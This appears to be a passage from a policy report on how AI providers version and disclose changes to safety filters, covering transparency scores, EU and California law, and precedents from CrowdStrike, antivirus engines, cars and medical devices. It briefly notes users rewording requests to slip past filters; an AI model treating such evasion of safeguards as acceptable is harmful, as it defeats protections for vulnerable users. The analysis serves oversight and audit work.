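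*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of an annual survey of what AI companies make public, gives some idea of how often scorers disagree. Two people separately scored 13 companies on 100 questions and disagreed on 138 of the 1,300 answers. At the same rate, a second scorer would have disputed about 27 of the Scorecard's provider scores, though the Scorecard's questions may be easier or harder to judge.

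The Index's researchers also sent each company its initial scores. After the companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures, the average score rose by 9.71 points out of 100. Some of that increase came from new information rather than from correcting earlier mistakes. Abraham and Bucknall don't report giving providers a similar chance to respond, so they may have missed some existing disclosures. Meta's low score is especially uncertain because its API was available only as a preview or through a waiting list for part of the study.

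Every company in the Index got a point for having a changelog, whereas the Scorecard also covers what the changelog contains. Wan and colleagues found no versioning protocol at six companies: Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. They warn that developers who use those companies' models may struggle to understand changes or to confirm they have the right version.

Abraham and Bucknall write that disclosure after release is one of the weakest areas in the Index. Scores were low for disclosure of how people use the models (25 percent) and of the models' effects (29 percent). But companies averaged 69 percent on questions about releases, which include changelogs and versioning. They averaged 43 percent on monitoring after release, slightly above their overall average of about 41. The monitoring questions cover topics such as incident reports and rewards for finding flaws, not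 whether a company announces a new filter.

A company's general transparency is therefore a poor guide to how well it documents updates. AI21 scored 66 on the Index, the third highest, but came second to last on the Scorecard. xAI shared last place on the Index with a score of 14 but tied for fifth on the Scorecard.

Abraham and Bucknall say they measured disclosure rather than conduct. Meta may keep excellent internal records, and OpenAI ranked first even though it had introduced its safety router without announcing it.

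### What has changed since

None of the nine providers appears to have replied publicly to the Scorecard. The researchers accessed many of the documents in May 2026, and some practices have changed since then, though nothing suggests that the Scorecard caused the changes. For example, the researchers did not score routing because no provider disclosed it in API responses, but since June, Anthropic's API has recorded when a flagged request to Fable 5 falls back to another model.

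OpenAI may be documenting updates more regularly. In March 2026, its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) still used a family-style label, "gpt-5.4-thinking". By late 2026, its *Deployment safety* page listed an addendum for the 29 October update to GPT-6 Luna and another document for October updates to GPT-6 Sol and Luna. A dated addendum is easier to match to an update than a single card for a whole family. But OpenAI had already published one for GPT-5 in 2025, and a date in the title doesn't show that developers can request the exact version tested.

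DeepSeek's changelog has also become more informative about its chatbot. On 31 July, the company said that an update applied only to the API and that the models in its app and on its website had not changed. On 17 October, it announced that the app, website and API had all moved to V4.1-Flash-1017. That entry seems to satisfy the question about chatbot versions, on which every provider had scored zero.

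In November, DeepSeek gave developers access to a safety check like the one in its app. If a developer turns it on, the service reviews both the user's message and the model's reply, and returns a refusal marker when it finds a risk. Auditors who leave it off are testing the model without this filter. They can record whether the check was on, but DeepSeek's announcement doesn't give a version for it.

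## What the law requires when a filter changes

Providers disclose most information about their filters voluntarily. Laws in the European Union and California require some records, tests and reports, but whether they cover a particular change depends mainly on which product contains the filter.

Suppose a company uses the same classifier in three products to score messages for signs of self-harm. Its chatbot responds to a flagged message with the number of a crisis line, its tool for ambulance services moves flagged messages to the front of the queue, and its very large social network hides flagged posts. If the company raises the threshold for flagging from 0.5 to 0.7, a message that scores 0.6 no longer triggers any of these actions.

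| Product and rules | Record the change? | Tell the public? | Test again? | Report a resulting death? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: EU rules for AI systems | No | No | No | No |
| Ambulance tool: EU high-risk rules | Yes | No | If the change is "substantial" | Yes |
| Model behind the chatbot: EU rules for the most powerful models | If it affects a "systemic" risk | No | If it undermines the case for the model's safety | Yes |
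| Social network: Digital Services Act | No specific duty | Only if the terms change significantly | In the yearly audit, if the auditor selects it | No general duty |
| Chatbot: California's SB 53 | No specific duty | If the model is "substantially modified" | No specific duty | Only in certain catastrophic incidents |

### The chatbot

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, reserves most of its duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for recruitment, exam grading and emergency dispatch, and safety components of products such as medical devices. A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because a suicidal person might use it. The company must tell people they are talking to an AI, but the Act's rules for AI systems don't require it to record, announce or test the new threshold.

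The European Commission also says, in its answers to common questions about the Act, that the evolution of an AI system in principle "does not have legal implications" unless the system is high-risk. On that basis, the Act's rules for AI systems would not require OpenAI to announce something like ChatGPT's safety router even now.

A customer can bring the chatbot under the stricter rules by using it for something else. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank paper with support from companies including Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose AI system to build a tool for ranking job applicants. That company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and it may depend on filters that someone else controls. Under the 2026 amendments to the Act, it must have a written agreement with its supplier about the information and technical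 access it needs. The amendments don't specifically mention notice of filter changes, so the company should ask for it in the agreement.

### Records for the ambulance tool

The ambulance tool is high-risk because it helps decide who gets emergency care first. Its provider must write technical documentation before launch, keep it up to date, and describe in it relevant changes over the system's life, such as the new threshold (Article 11 and Annex IV). The provider must keep this documentation for ten years (Article 18).

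The tool must also log events automatically (Article 12). The company (Article 19) and the ambulance service (Article 26(6)) must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, but the Act doesn't prescribe what each entry contains, except for biometric identification. A company could therefore log that the tool scored a message without logging the classifier's version. An investigator would then have to match the time of the message to the documentation, which would work only if the company had recorded exactly when the change took effect.

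Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough, as the dates in the Raine case show. If a family complained eight months after a death, the documentation would still show that the company had raised the threshold. But the company could already have deleted the log of the message's score, unless another law required it to keep the log longer.

The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions. It has five years to act on an infringement. It can order a company to keep all the data and documents the Office needs to assess compliance, much as the Commission did with X over Grok, but the order doesn't help if the company has already deleted the logs.

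These record-keeping duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
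| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as emergency dispatch and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

If the company launches the tool before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only once it makes "significant changes" to the tool's design after that date. This gives the company a reason to leave an outdated filter alone, or to insist that its changes are minor. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, which include many ambulance services, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

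### When a change is "substantial"

The company must record the new threshold after any change, but it must repeat the tool's conformity assessment, the process of showing that the tool meets the high-risk requirements, only if the change is substantial. According to CERRE, a change is a substantial modification under Article 3(23) if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new assessment. For most listed uses, including emergency dispatch, the provider carries out this assessment itself, so even a substantial change need not lead to an outside test.

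The new threshold doesn't alter the tool's purpose, so the question is whether it affects compliance. There are two ways to read this condition.

**Filters are part of the assessed system.** The high-risk requirements cover accuracy and robustness, and the company presumably showed that the tool met them at a threshold of 0.5. In the invented audit at the start, the same rise in threshold nearly doubled the number of harmful messages missed. It would be hard to argue that such an increase is irrelevant to whether an emergency tool is accurate enough. CERRE lists changed safety thresholds, reconfigured filters and replaced guardrails among the changes that may alter a system's risk. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page also supports this view, because the recital calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance. Recitals help to interpret a law but aren't binding,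 and the definition itself uses the narrower wording "is affected".

**Filter updates are routine maintenance.** The Act borrows the idea of substantial modification from EU product law. The Commission's Blue Guide to that law treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. If every change required a new assessment, a company might leave a known weakness open to attack for weeks while it completed the paperwork.

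The definition doesn't support either reading for every filter change, because it depends on the effect of the change rather than on which component changed. If the company adds a newly popular misspelling of a self-harm term to a list, the tool still does what the assessment described, only slightly better. But if the company raises the threshold and nearly doubles the number of missed emergencies, it is hard to call that maintenance. Re-testing may also be less of a burden than it sounds, since the Blue Guide doesn't require companies to repeat tests of aspects that the change doesn't affect.

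However, the company can avoid a new assessment by planning ahead. If its initial assessment covers any threshold from 0.4 to 0.8, a move to 0.7 counts as a planned change. This is sensible if the company has tested the tool across that range and found it acceptable throughout. But a company could also describe its plans so broadly that almost nothing counts as unplanned. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A regulator should ask for test results at both ends of any range a provider claims to have planned for.

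The duty can also fall on the customer. Suppose the ambulance service itself raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 through a settings menu. If that is a substantial modification, the ambulance service becomes the provider of the modified tool and takes on the provider's duties. The company must then give it the technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failures, and allow it access for testing. Most customers probably don't expect changing a setting to make them legally responsible for the whole product. CERRE describes a similar case, where a personnel department lowers the cut-off for shortlisting job applicants through the vendor's own interface, and treats it as unclear.

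The definition also works badly when several systems depend on one another. CERRE imagines a hospital where one company's software rates how risky surgery is for each patient, and another company's software uses that rating to decide how sensitive its alarms should be after the operation. The first company improves its ratings for elderly patients, as it had planned from the start, so the change isn't a substantial modification. But the alarms may now work less well, even though their software hasn't changed, because their maker tested them with the old ratings.

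Companies often test a new version on randomly chosen users before releasing it to everyone, so two thresholds may be in use on the same day. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions, and CERRE asks for clearer guidance on whether these trials are exempt.

The Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to CERRE. The other draft guidelines it published on 19 May help companies decide whether a system is high-risk (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

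The Commission has addressed a similar problem in draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products that defines "substantial modification" in almost the same way. The test in that draft is whether a software update creates new ways to attack a product, or makes a known risk more likely or more harmful. By the same test, raising the self-harm threshold would probably be a substantial modification, because it makes a known risk (missing an emergency) more likely. Lowering the threshold would reduce that risk, but the stricter filter wouldn't necessarily be safer, because it would create more false alarms, which could delay help for other patients.

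### After a death

If someone dies after the ambulance tool misses a message, the provider must report the death to the authorities as soon as it suspects that the tool caused it, and no later than 10 days after learning of the incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* page lists other time limits of two days for widespread infringements and some other incidents, and 15 days for the rest. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

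The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Under Article 73(6), it must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

This rule is useful but fairly weak. The provider has to inform the authorities but doesn't have to wait for their permission, so it could lower the threshold minutes after emailing them. Allowing this is probably right when other people may be in danger. But Article 73(6) doesn't require the provider to save a working copy of the old configuration. Without one, the authorities will know that the tool has changed but won't be able to test the version that missed the message.

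The rule's scope is also uncertain. It restricts investigations that alter the system, and a provider could argue that lowering the threshold is a repair, not an investigation. I expect a regulator would disagree, because the article makes corrective action part of the investigation. The rule also appears in a paragraph about what happens after the provider reports the incident. A provider that learned of a death on Monday, changed the filter on Tuesday and reported the death on Friday could claim that the rule didn't yet apply on Tuesday. A cautious provider would save the old configuration, tell the authorities and then make the repair, which could all happen on the same day.

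Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it would not have applied to Grok's system prompt or to ChatGPT's conversations with Adam Raine. The 2026 amendments did not postpone Article 73, but they did postpone the rules that define high-risk systems, so it probably has no practical effect until December 2027. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on reporting serious incidents excludes incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models, whose providers have a separate reporting duty.

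### The model behind the chatbot

The company may still have duties as the developer of the model in its chatbot. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful of these models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks (roughly, risks of very large-scale harm) and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

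Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. In its transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories promise to keep their model documentation current. According to the law firm Freshfields, they must also retain it as evidence and protect it from unintended alterations. These duties guard against accidental changes but fall short of the tamper-evident records that Ojewale and colleagues recommend.

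Abraham and Bucknall criticise current rules for focusing on models when many changes happen in the software around them. The criticism is fair for the rules on general-purpose models, but the high-risk rules apply to whole systems. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), the part of the Code for the most powerful models, states that it is relevant only to models, not to AI systems. It still partly covers the filters around a model, since it gives filtering of inputs and outputs as an example of a safety measure, and signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safety measures work.

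Under the chapter, each developer sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The examples in the Code include new capabilities, new uses, serious incidents and better methods of evaluation. Weakening a filter isn't one of the examples, but it would require an update if the justification depended on the filter, whereas making a filter stricter normally would not. Developers must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

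Changing the self-harm threshold probably wouldn't require an update, because the Code concentrates on four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. The August change to Claude Fable 5's biology filter, which let the model answer many more questions, is more likely to require one. If the new classifier stops dangerous requests as well as the old one did, the reasons for considering the model safe still hold. If some dangerous requests now get through, Anthropic may need to update its report. Outsiders can't easily check this, since developers send the full reports to the AI Office and don't have to publish them.

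Signatories must also decide who is responsible for these judgements. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles that each developer must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking that the whole process works. The developer must describe this arrangement in its safety framework, so an investigator should be able to find out who was responsible for a risk, though not necessarily who approved a particular threshold.

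The duty to report incidents is broader than the duty to update reports. If someone dies after the chatbot misses a message, the developer may have to report the death even though the chatbot isn't high-risk. The Code allows ten days to report a death. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. These deadlines apply when a developer reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, so it can't wait for proof. But a developer might not suspect its model if nobody has checked whether a recent filter change affected the conversation.

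In November 2026, the Commission requested more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including how the two companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups warn that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. For filters, verification would require records that the Commission could compare with the running system.

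### When a weak filter can make a system illegal

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has barred companies from releasing an AI system in the EU that foreseeably makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the system has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. This applies to every AI system, not just high-risk ones. The European Union lists prompt guardrails, content classifiers and filters among the possible safeguards, and expects providers to correct misuse that they observe or that others report.

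If the company in the example had loosened a nudity filter instead of a self-harm classifier, it could have turned a legal image generator into a prohibited one. The ban applies to placing a system on the market or putting it into service, so a company might argue that its filters were adequate on that day and that it weakened them only later. The duty to correct misuse makes this a poor defence, but no court has tested it yet.

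Under the law, safeguards must "demonstrably" prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The provider doesn't have to number each version of the filter, but it can hardly demonstrate that its safeguards met this standard on a particular day if it doesn't know which filter was running.

### The social network

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires them to tell users about significant changes to their terms. The company's terms presumably prohibit encouraging self-harm but don't mention a score, so the new threshold would not change them and the company would not have to announce it.

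When the company hides a post, it must give the author a statement of reasons and disclose in it whether it used automated tools. It doesn't have to include the classifier's version or the post's score. Nobody gets a statement about a post that stays up, so users won't hear about the posts that the old threshold would have hidden. Platforms also send their statements to a public database that the Commission runs, but a fall in the number of statements about self-harm wouldn't by itself show that a filter had been relaxed.

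Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks of their services each year, including risks from their moderation systems, and keep the supporting documents for at least three years. They must assess the risks again before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. A company would probably argue that changing a filter's threshold doesn't count as launching a feature.

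These platforms must also pay for a yearly independent audit. Delegated Regulation 2024/436, which sets out the detailed audit rules, requires auditors to gather enough evidence for a "reasonable" level of assurance. Auditors can test algorithms, and the platform must give them access to the data and systems they need.

A yearly audit is poorly suited to a filter that can change every week. Suppose the audit covers June to May and the company raises the threshold on 1 March. An auditor who tests the filter in April will see only the new threshold, although the old one was in place for nine of the twelve months, and a test in January will show only the old one. To cover the whole year, the auditor needs a dated list of changes and a way to test both versions. The right of access helps, but the auditor can't test an old version that the company has deleted. The company has up to three months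 after receiving the report to publish it, and may change the filter again in the meantime.

DSA audits also matter for AI systems that are part of very large platforms, as Grok is on X. For these systems, the European Union wants the AI Office to start with the platform's own risk assessments, safety measures and audits under the DSA. This avoids duplicate work only if those documents cover the AI system, and X's risk reports did not mention Grok as a risk. The AI Office can still investigate on its own.

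### The chatbot in California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law sets no threshold for "substantially modified", but each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification qualifies. The same change could therefore require a report from one company but not from another.

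A new self-harm threshold probably wouldn't count as a change to the model under any company's definition. SB 53 refers to modified models, while the classifier is a separate component, and the law focuses on catastrophes. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes these as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must report certain critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A single suicide after the classifier missed a message would almost certainly not have to be reported.

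A filter change is more likely to break SB 53 if the company has promised to keep the filter, because the law requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. If a framework promises a certain biology filter and the company quietly weakens that filter, the company may be in breach even though the model is the same. The company can change the framework instead, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and explain the reasons.

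In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's system card. According to Nolan, the California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

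OpenAI may be right about what it meant, but a company that can explain its promise after the release has a lot of room to decide whether it kept that promise. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the law demands little, since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. A framework that named its filters by version would leave less to argue about.

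Another California law, SB 243, is more relevant to the self-harm threshold. It also took effect in January 2026 and covers "companion" chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. Whether a general chatbot counts is debatable. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including by referring at-risk users to crisis services, and must publish details of the protocol on their websites. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

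If the company raised its threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, this number would probably fall. SB 243 doesn't specifically require the company to report the threshold with the number, so a reader could conclude that fewer users were in distress that year when the filter had only become less sensitive.

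## How software, cars and medical devices record changes

Companies in other industries also change their products after testing or approval, and many have established ways to record the changes. AI providers could copy several of these practices, though not all suit every part of a safety filter.

### Version numbers, hashes and lock files

Most software relies on packages, pieces of code that other people maintain and update. Programmers have developed five habits for dealing with those updates. The table shows how well each one transfers to a safety filter.

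| Practice | Rule list | Threshold | System prompt | Classifier weights | Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers that signal incompatible changes | Partly | Partly | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly |
| Releases that never change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If its destinations are fixed too |
| Content hashes | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Yes, for its settings |
| Lock files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
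| Staged release and rollback | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the provider keeps the old weights | If the old destination still runs |

Many programmers number their releases according to *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*. In a package's version number, such as 3.1.0, the last number goes up when the maintainers fix a bug, the middle one when they add a feature, and the first when they make a change that could break programs that use the package. A developer who needs a feature from 3.1.0 can therefore accept any later version below 4.0.0.

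This numbering works because the maintainers must first declare what other programs may rely on. A filter provider could do that for the format of the filter's replies, but doing it for the verdicts would be harder. If the provider stops the filter from blocking a harmless medical question, it might reasonably call that a bug fix and raise only the last part of the version number, even though the change alters an auditor's test result.

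The numbers work somewhat better for rule lists and thresholds because the direction of the change is clear. Adding a blocking rule can only make the filter stricter, and raising the threshold can only make it looser. A new system prompt or a retrained classifier can make the filter stricter on some inputs and looser on others. Giving a router a new destination can change the answer to every request it redirects.

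Under SemVer, maintainers also may not change a version after releasing it and must publish any correction under a new number. This rule suits every part of a filter, but a router also needs to send requests to fixed snapshots rather than aliases.

Users can check that a release hasn't changed by computing its content hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the file does. Classifier weights with matching hashes are identical, though different hardware or serving software may still shift a borderline score. Recording a threshold as a number is simpler than hashing it. Hashing the number alone wouldn't keep it secret, since an attacker could hash every value from 0.01 to 0.99 and look for a match.

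A lock file lists the exact version of every package in a program, usually with its hash. Without one, a developer who asks for "3.1.0 or later" in March might get 3.1.0, and a colleague who installs the same program in May might get 3.2.0. With a lock file, both get the same packages. A lock file for a filter would list the whole safety configuration, including the threshold and the router's destinations.

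Finally, companies often release an update to a small group of users, watch for problems and then extend it in stages. If something goes wrong, they roll back to the previous version. Auditors need records of both the staged release and any rollback, including which users received the update and when the company restored the old rules.

### CrowdStrike's content file, July 2024

CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on each customer's computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent a new file to its Windows sensors, and computers that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines.

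CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated Falcon. One was through new versions of the sensor, which the company tested extensively and released in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. Customers could install the latest version or stay one or two versions behind.

The file that caused the crashes was "Rapid Response Content", a set of patterns the sensor uses to look for particular behaviour. CrowdStrike ran automated checks on these files but did not release them in stages. It sent them out 10 to 12 times a day, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*. Customers who chose to stay on an older version of the sensor still received them. On 19 July, running an older version helped only if it predated version 7.11, which CrowdStrike had released in February.

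CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in version 7.11. The definition of a new type of pattern had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm at first because the early patterns had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field. On 19 July, a new pattern required a specific value there. The sensor tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automated checker had let the file through because it was also designed for 21 values.

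The faulty code had therefore been on customers' computers for months before a new file exposed it. CrowdStrike accurately describes such files as "configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver", but the file could still crash the computer.

CrowdStrike puts each new Windows sensor through a Microsoft certification programme, using the content files that are current at the time, so certification also couldn't cover a file that CrowdStrike wrote months later.

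AI providers often treat filter rules as data too, and edit them without the name, launch date and system card that a new model usually gets. Customers who pin the model may still receive the new rules, just as Falcon customers received the new file. Filter failures are also harder to notice than a crashed computer, because a filter that starts to let through threats of violence will appear to work normally.

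After the crash, CrowdStrike began releasing content in stages and gave customers more control over it. CrowdStrike's *default_content_update_policy* lists the settings for four categories of content:

- Customers can choose early access or general release.
- They can delay a general release by up to 72 hours.
- They can pin the content to a specific version.
- They can pause updates, except for content that CrowdStrike considers critical to the system.

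CrowdStrike customers can also set different update schedules for test machines and critical ones, and see when each computer last received an update, according to the company's *One Year Later* (2025). These controls go further than guardrail versions on Amazon Bedrock, which record the customer's settings but don't necessarily keep AWS's classifier unchanged.

At 10 to 12 updates a day, a customer who delays them by 72 hours could be more than 30 behind, and attackers would have three extra days to use a new technique. A hospital might accept that risk on the computers in its operating theatres but take updates immediately on its office laptops.

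### Antivirus verdicts on the same files

Antivirus software is the closest precedent for a safety filter that must change daily. It classifies files as harmful or harmless, and people who write harmful files keep trying to evade it. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) measured how often its verdicts change. They used VirusTotal, which submits a file to more than 70 antivirus engines and reports each engine's verdict.

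The study followed 14,423 Windows programs first submitted on 31 August 2018. About half had a malicious verdict from at least one engine that day, and the rest had none. The researchers had VirusTotal rescan every program daily for 13 months, then analysed the verdicts of 65 engines. The programs never changed, so any change in a verdict must have come from the scanning.

Zhu and colleagues counted 2,571,809 "flips", in which an engine's verdict changed from malicious to benign or back between one scan and the next. Flips occurred in only about one in 130 daily verdicts, but just 9 percent of the programs had none during the whole period. About 68 percent of the flips were part of brief glitches, in which an engine changed its verdict and then quickly changed it back.

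VirusTotal's responses include each engine's version number and the date of its last update, which allowed the researchers to look for causes.

| What the records showed | Share of flips |
|---|---|
| The engine had a newer update but the same version number | 58% |
| The engine had a newer update and a higher version number | 8% |
| Different servers apparently ran different versions or updates | 3% |
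| The version and update date were the same, but the verdict differed | 15% |
| The version or update date was missing | 15% |

In about seven of every eight flips that followed an update, the version number had not changed. Researchers who saved only the version number would have missed most of these updates, but they could have detected them from the date. Antivirus companies are under at least as much pressure from attackers as AI providers are, and they still supply a date with most verdicts. This is good evidence that a provider can update a filter quickly and label its output. However, the date doesn't show what changed, and it doesn't let anyone run the old engine again.

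When servers run different updates, as in a staged release, an audit's results can depend on the day of testing. On one day of the study, CrowdStrike's engine changed its verdict on 3,739 programs, then changed it back the next day. For most of these programs, VirusTotal had used an update from 2019 that day and one from 2018 on the days before and after. An auditor who tested only on that day would have recorded verdicts that were reversed the next day. Testing on three consecutive days would have exposed the glitch.

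Of 115 earlier papers that used VirusTotal, 104 relied on a single scan. The most common method was to call a file malicious if at least one engine flagged it. By that rule, 41.6 percent of the programs in the study would have switched between malicious and benign at some point. Requiring two engines to flag a file reduced this to 3.1 percent.

A stable verdict can still be wrong. The only engine that never changed a verdict had labelled every program benign. *LAMDA* (2025), a dataset of Android malware, tracks how verdicts change over the years as antivirus engines improve, and warns that fixed labels can quickly become obsolete. Researchers therefore need the new verdict to judge the file and the old one to understand earlier studies.

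### Steering software and its approval

In countries that apply the United Nations' vehicle regulations, an authority approves each type of vehicle against requirements for parts such as brakes and steering. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets requirements for how carmakers manage software updates and for the vehicles that receive them.

The regulation connects the two with an identifier called the RXSWIN, where X is the number of a UN regulation. The identifier covers only software relevant to approval under Regulation X. UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, gives the example of steering, which falls under Regulation 79. The carmaker would start the identifier with "RX79" and add its own number for that version of the steering software.

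A carmaker that wants to change how strongly a car steers itself back into its lane must first work out whether the change affects the steering approval. If it does, the carmaker asks the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one, and gives the new software a new RXSWIN. A new radio menu wouldn't affect the number. The carmaker must also keep a register of the software covered by each RXSWIN before and after an update. After a crash, an investigator can use the car's RXSWIN to find out which approved steering software it was supposed to be running.

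An AI provider could give its safety configuration a similar number, separate from the app's version number. Auditors could then ignore the many updates that only change the interface. But someone would have to decide which changes are relevant to safety. For steering, that decision starts from the written requirements in Regulation 79, and most chatbot filters have no equivalent requirements.

The system has been difficult to set up even for cars. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, called on countries to harmonise their laws so that updates relevant to approval could reach cars already on the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* describes later questions about when a carmaker has to assign an RXSWIN. One proposed answer is that every approval assessed during an update needs one, unless the carmaker plans no software updates for the approved system.

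### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, and some later changes require another application. This is awkward for manufacturers of AI software, who may want to retrain it several times a year. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews a set of future changes in advance. As *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains, the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application each time.

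In the plan's three parts, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

As an invented example, a company sells software that warns nurses when a patient in intensive care is getting worse. Its plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Content |
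|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retrain the software up to four times a year to reduce false alarms |
| Method | Test each version on 2,000 patient records kept out of training, and release it only if it catches at least 95% of emergencies |
| Impact assessment | Fewer false alarms could mean more missed emergencies, which the 95% minimum is meant to limit |

Under the plan, the company can release a retrained version that catches 96 percent of emergencies, but not one that catches 93 percent, no matter how many false alarms it prevents. The company would probably need a new application to use the software on newborns, whom the plan doesn't cover.

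The same approach would have worked for the invented audit at the start. A plan could have allowed any threshold from 0.4 to 0.8, as long as the filter missed no more than 15 percent of harmful messages. The provider's move from 0.5 to 0.7 was within that range but would have exceeded the limit on misses, which rose from 12 to 21 percent.

A change control plan lets the FDA object before the device goes on sale if the plan's range is too broad or its test too easy. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, allows self-assessment for most listed high-risk uses. The FDA's guidance on what to put in a plan is nonbinding, so a manufacturer may be able to justify a different approach.

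### Attackers, servers and approving bodies

People reword their requests to get past an AI safety filter, so a filter that passes its test one day may fail badly the next. Cars and medical devices sometimes face hackers too, but most of what they have to cope with, such as bad weather, worn parts and unusual patients, doesn't adapt to defeat them. The FDA's approach could still cover a type of repair to a filter, such as adding phrases to a blocklist, but writing a test for a jailbreak that nobody has invented yet is much harder. Waiting for approval before every repair, as a carmaker may have to for steering software, would also help attackers.

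Antivirus companies do face attackers, which makes their practice more relevant, but their software often runs on the customer's computer. Falcon writes its content files to the customer's disk, so an investigator who preserves the disk can examine them. Developers can likewise keep a copy of a package and check its hash. Most AI filters run on the provider's servers, so a customer who pins a version has to trust that the provider is running it, and can't keep a copy in case the provider withdraws it.

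Central servers do have some advantages. The provider can repair a filter for everyone at once and roll back a bad update without touching customers' machines. CrowdStrike withdrew its file within 78 minutes, but Microsoft still had to publish instructions for repairing computers by hand. The provider could also log the exact configuration behind every decision, which would be harder across millions of separate computers.

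Filters also seldom have an outside body that approves them. An RXSWIN is useful partly because an authority has approved the software it refers to, and a change control plan has force because the FDA has reviewed it. A chatbot company that adopted either practice on its own would decide which changes count, write the test and grade the result. Some practices don't depend on a regulator, though. The antivirus engines on VirusTotal report their update dates, and CrowdStrike added content pinning after customers asked for more control.

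## Proposals for pinned safety configurations

A provider could give each safety configuration a fixed identifier, record which one handled each message, and keep old configurations usable. An investigator could then take a message that a filter blocked a year earlier and replay it under the same configuration. Researchers have proposed ways to do parts of this. The simplest adds one field to each response, while others need special chips or cryptography that is still too slow for a chatbot.

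### One blocked message, replayed a year later

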